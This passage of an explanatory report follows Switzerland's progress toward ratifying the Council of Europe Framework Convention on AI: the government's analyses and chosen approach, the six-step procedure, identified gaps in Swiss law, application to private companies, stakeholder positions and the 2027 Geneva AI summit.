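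The EU's ratification is weak evidence that the treaty had to be flexible, because the EU had asked for a stricter text. Its Article 3 declaration applies Chapters II to VI to companies through the AI Act. Norway has also chosen full application. Ukraine, the only other signatory with an Article 3 declaration in the Dutch register, has chosen to take other appropriate measures instead.

The negotiators weakened the minimum standard for every country partly to win over the United States, which is unlikely to ratify the treaty. Ratification would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate, and according to Swissinfo, even before the final round of negotiations American lawmakers widely doubted that the treaty could get one. In 2025, Hoxtell called ratification "highly unlikely" under President Trump, who has rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

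The concession secured an American signature, which may encourage other countries to join, as Schneider hoped. It also satisfied four other governments, which are more likely to ratify. So far, though, this defence of the concession holds only for signatures. Canada may be the first real test of whether it also holds for ratifications, having threatened not to sign but since tried to speed up its ratification.

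## Switzerland's path from signature to ratification

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, decided to ratify the Framework Convention and make the necessary changes to Swiss law. It also said that work on AI rules for particular sectors, such as healthcare and transport, would continue. The government wants the legal changes to be as sector-specific as possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. It does not plan a Swiss version of the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm Homburger's *Swiss AI Regulation*, another aim is to avoid a "Swiss finish" that would burden Swiss companies more than their competitors in the EU.

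### The analyses behind the decision

In 2019 a working group of federal departments concluded that existing law was broadly sufficient for AI. The technology and foreign regulation both changed after that, and on 22 November 2023, while Schneider's committee was still negotiating, the Federal Council ordered a new review. It asked OFCOM and the foreign ministry's Europe division to set out, by the end of 2024, possible approaches compatible with both the treaty and the AI Act.

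The result was OFCOM's *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), an overview based mainly on three analyses:

- A country analysis compared regulation in 20 countries. OFCOM found that no single approach was prevailing, but that all 20 countries saw a need to act. Most had a national AI strategy or action plan, which Switzerland lacked.
- A sectoral analysis covered existing and planned federal rules. Different sectors faced similar problems, OFCOM found, above all opaque decisions, data protection and discrimination, although their relative importance varied.
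- A legal analysis, the Federal Office of Justice's *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), compared Swiss law with the treaty and the AI Act. It found that Swiss law already applies to AI but would need additions before ratification. Moving closer to the AI Act would take far more legislation.

OFCOM, Schneider's employer, helped advise the government on a treaty whose negotiations he had chaired. But the Federal Office of Justice, which belongs to a different department, assessed what the treaty would require of Switzerland. OFCOM's contributions to the legal analysis concerned the AI Act.

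The overview offered the Federal Council three approaches, each going further than the one before:

1. Continue to regulate AI by topic and sector, without ratifying the treaty or proposing general rules.
2. Ratify the treaty. In a minimal version, the state would have more extensive obligations than private parties. In a fuller version, their obligations would be similar.
3. Ratify the treaty and also follow the AI Act's approach to products. This could make it easier to sell Swiss products in the EU, but would mean dense regulation at home.

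The Federal Council chose the second approach. The law firm CMS, in *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*, expects the new rules to apply primarily to public authorities, which would be closer to the minimal version, though how close will depend on the draft law. Although the Federal Council rejected the third approach, the EU's AI Act still applies to Swiss companies that supply AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output used there.

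### The signature

Federal Councillor Albert Rösti, whose department includes OFCOM, signed the treaty in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025. Switzerland was the 15th signatory, according to the Council of Europe (2025). By then the treaty had been open for signature for more than six months. Switzerland had missed the first signing ceremony, even though a Swiss diplomat had chaired the negotiations.

The Federal Council's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives no reason for the interval. The dates suggest that the government may have wanted to settle its domestic policy first. When the CAI adopted the text in March 2024, the government was already waiting for its own analysis, as The Swiss Times reported in *Council of Europe committee draws up AI agreement with "global reach"*. It received the analysis in February 2025, decided to ratify and signed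 six weeks later.

### Where the procedure stands

In Switzerland the Federal Council signs and ratifies treaties, but it needs parliament's approval to ratify one of this importance. In December 2026 the country was still at the first of six steps:

1. **Draft law (under way).** The Federal Office of Justice is preparing the changes to Swiss law.
2. **Consultation (planned for spring 2027).** Cantons, parties and interest groups comment on the draft, normally for at least three months.
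3. **Government dispatch.** The Federal Council revises the draft and sends it to parliament with an explanation and a request to approve the treaty.
4. **Parliamentary approval.** Both chambers, the National Council and the Council of States, have to agree.
5. **Possible referendum.** A treaty that requires new federal legislation is open to an optional referendum. Opponents can force a popular vote by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days.
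6. **Ratification.** The Federal Council deposits a formal document with the Council of Europe, along with its Article 3 declaration on private companies if it has not already made one.

The government had promised a draft ready for consultation by the end of 2026, a date that still appears on the Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* page. On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of interim progress, and OFCOM gave spring 2027 as the date for the consultation. Neither OFCOM nor Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026), which reported the new date, gave a reason for the change.

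The delay is only a few months, but the remaining steps will take much longer. A three-month consultation starting in spring 2027 would end that summer at the earliest, and the government would then have to evaluate the responses and write its dispatch. Switzerland holds parliamentary elections in October 2027, so the new parliament will probably decide on the treaty. Ratification before 2028 therefore looks unlikely, even if nobody calls a referendum.

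### Binding rules and voluntary measures

Since February 2025 the federal administration has worked on two strands. The Federal Office of Justice leads the binding strand with OFCOM and the foreign ministry, whose Directorate of International Law handles the treaty questions. The draft from this strand will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The Federal Chancellery's earlier list of main topics did not mention risk assessment, although it is one of the largest gaps between Swiss law and the treaty.

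OFCOM coordinates the voluntary measures with the Federal Office of Justice, the foreign ministry and the economics department. These measures cover dialogues with industries, guidelines, industry standards and company commitments. The Federal Council asked for an implementation plan by the end of 2026.

In October 2026 OFCOM presented the first two results, a report and a guide. The report covers current and planned measures in sectors such as transport, energy, health and media, and is based on a survey of all federal agencies. The guide is for associations and companies that want to write their own AI code of conduct. It contains model text at three levels of detail and a suggested process for drawing up a code. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) describes these voluntary measures as a supplement to the binding rules.

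The main argument for the voluntary strand is speed, because an industry can adopt a code at once while legislation usually takes several years. On 10 February 2026, Rösti discussed the voluntary strand with an advisory board of people from politics, business, academia and civil society, who heard ideas for self-regulation from the media and energy industries. The participants broadly supported the two-strand approach, according to the Federal Council's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026). But a voluntary code binds only those who accept it, and the Federal Office of Justice doubts that self-regulation alone could meet the treaty's aims in Switzerland.

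### What Swiss law lacks

The treaty is not self-executing, as the law firm Bär & Karrer explains in *No Swiss AI Act* (2025). People could not sue a company under the treaty itself, so its effect in Switzerland depends on the laws parliament passes to implement it.

The Federal Office of Justice went through the treaty article by article and sorted its provisions into three groups:

| State of Swiss law | Main treaty provisions |
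|---|---|
| Appears sufficient | Integrity of democratic processes and respect for the rule of law (Article 5); public consultation (Article 19) |
| Has relevant rules, but they do not go far enough | Transparency and oversight (Article 8); safe innovation (Article 13); remedies (Article 14); procedural safeguards (Article 15) |
| Covers only isolated aspects | Risk and impact management (Article 16); effective supervision (Article 26) |

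The treaty requires a general framework for assessing the risks of AI systems, which Swiss law lacks. The Data Protection Act requires impact assessments only for some uses of personal data. For example, a public office might introduce a chatbot that answers questions about an upcoming vote. If the chatbot processed hardly any personal data, the Act might not require an assessment, even though wrong answers could mislead voters. Under the treaty, the state would have to ensure that someone assessed that risk and acted on the findings.

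Switzerland has a similar gap in supervision. It has independent authorities for particular fields, including the Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner, but none whose powers cover the whole treaty. Parliament would have to extend the powers of one or more existing bodies or create a new one. If several bodies shared the task, Parliament would also have to set rules for how they work together.

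CMS gives the labelling of AI-generated content as a typical example of the missing transparency rules. Homburger expects the draft to require such labels, and possibly to restrict AI surveillance such as facial recognition and to regulate political advertising on social media. These are lawyers' forecasts from 2025, and the government has not published a draft to check them against. The Federal Office of Justice also recommends adding a definition of an AI system to Swiss law, which does not have one.

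A federal law will not close every gap, because the cantons would have to implement the treaty in their own areas of responsibility. These include most of education and the handling of personal data by cantonal and local authorities. The legal analysis did not examine cantonal law, so it does not show how much work the cantons face.

### How far the rules would bind companies

Article 3 lets a state either apply the treaty's main chapters (II to VI) to private companies or take other appropriate measures. The Federal Office of Justice doubts that administrative guidance or voluntary measures would be enough in Switzerland, because the constitution requires rules that impose important duties on companies or restrict their economic freedom to be based on an act of parliament. Seeing no other suitable measures, the office's lawyers assumed that Switzerland would apply those chapters to the private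 sector.

The Federal Office of Justice would apply the treaty to companies only where fundamental rights affect relations between private parties, now or as the law develops. Fundamental rights mainly protect people from the state, and only some have this further effect, which lawyers call "horizontal effect". It can be direct, when a person can invoke the right against another private party, or indirect, through an ordinary law that protects the right.

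Its examples of cases outside the treaty include a robot mower that cuts only half the lawn and a smart fridge set to the wrong temperature. In either case, a customer might have a claim for a faulty product, but no fundamental right is normally at stake. A company that uses AI to rank job applicants is different, because Swiss data protection and gender equality laws already apply to private employers. Companies that supply AI to public authorities may face further duties. CMS expects those authorities to pass on the treaty's obligations in their contracts.

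Switzerland has not yet made its Article 3 declaration. If the government follows its lawyers' August 2024 analysis, the declaration might state that Switzerland will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors wherever fundamental rights take effect between private parties. It could also mention the voluntary measures as a supplement. Such a declaration would go further than the treaty requires, although the Swiss delegation favoured the opt-in model in the negotiations. The analysis predates the Federal Council's decision and does not commit the government.

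According to the analysis, the delegation wanted the treaty to cover national security completely, whereas some other states wanted to exclude it. The final text lets each state decide, and the Federal Office of Justice assumed that Switzerland would apply the treaty to security activities, including those of its intelligence service. Swiss fundamental rights already apply to these activities, although the state can restrict them under the usual conditions.

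The Federal Office of Justice sees the European Court of Human Rights as a possible route to enforcement if Switzerland ratifies the treaty but fails to implement it. The court cannot enforce the AI treaty, but it could rule that a failure to act breached the European Convention on Human Rights if that convention also required the state to protect the person affected.

### Business groups and critics

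Economiesuisse, the Swiss business federation, welcomed the February 2025 decision. Its *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* supported relying on existing law and changing it only in specific places. Its position had hardened slightly by March 2026, when its paper *KI in der Schweiz* rejected any AI-specific law, particularly one on the EU model, and warned that hasty or excessive regulation could stifle the opportunities AI offers. The paper accepted that the public needed to be able to trust AI and that individual amendments might be necessary, provided they were flexible.

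This position is compatible with ratification, but a dispute over the draft law is likely. The Federal Office of Justice expects changes to several laws and sees a need for new rules on risk assessment and supervision. If these rules apply to companies in many sectors, businesses may see them as the AI-specific legislation they oppose, even if parliament spreads them across existing laws.

Critics think Switzerland is doing too little and taking too long. Angela Müller, who heads AlgorithmWatch CH, blamed intensive lobbying for the slow pace in a June 2026 interview with the news site Watson (Heimann, in *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»*). The government's approach suits economiesuisse, but that alone does not show that lobbying produced it. Müller also spoke before the October announcement, so she was not explaining the later consultation date.

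Müller wants AI companies to meet conditions before their products reach the market, and she wants further conditions for those who use AI. She also calls for publicly funded AI research, so that people need not depend on large technology companies. The treaty alone would not meet her first demand, because it sets no general requirements for bringing an AI system to market. Switzerland could adopt such requirements in its own law, but they would resemble the AI Act approach that the Federal Council rejected.

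### The Geneva summit and rules for severe risks

The government has taken a similar position on international rules. In Geneva on 8 July 2026, Rösti supported international AI regulation but wanted the framework to be as lean as possible, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026).

Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The Federal Council set out its broad plans in August 2026 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, 2026). At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, Rösti had expressed interest in hosting, and he did so again in Paris in 2025. According to government papers from OFCOM (2026), there is no formal procedure for choosing a host, and the previous, current and next hosts coordinate informally.

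Some members of parliament want to use the summit to start work on another treaty. In autumn 2026 Linda De Ventura, a Social Democratic member of the National Council, submitted a motion with 14 co-signatories. They asked the government to launch an international process in Geneva towards a binding agreement, as ambitious as possible, on severe risks from especially capable AI. Such an agreement would have a different purpose from the Framework Convention, which protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

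The Federal Council opposed the motion in November, although it shared some of the concern behind it, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Parliament can still overrule the Council, since a motion binds the government if both chambers adopt it.
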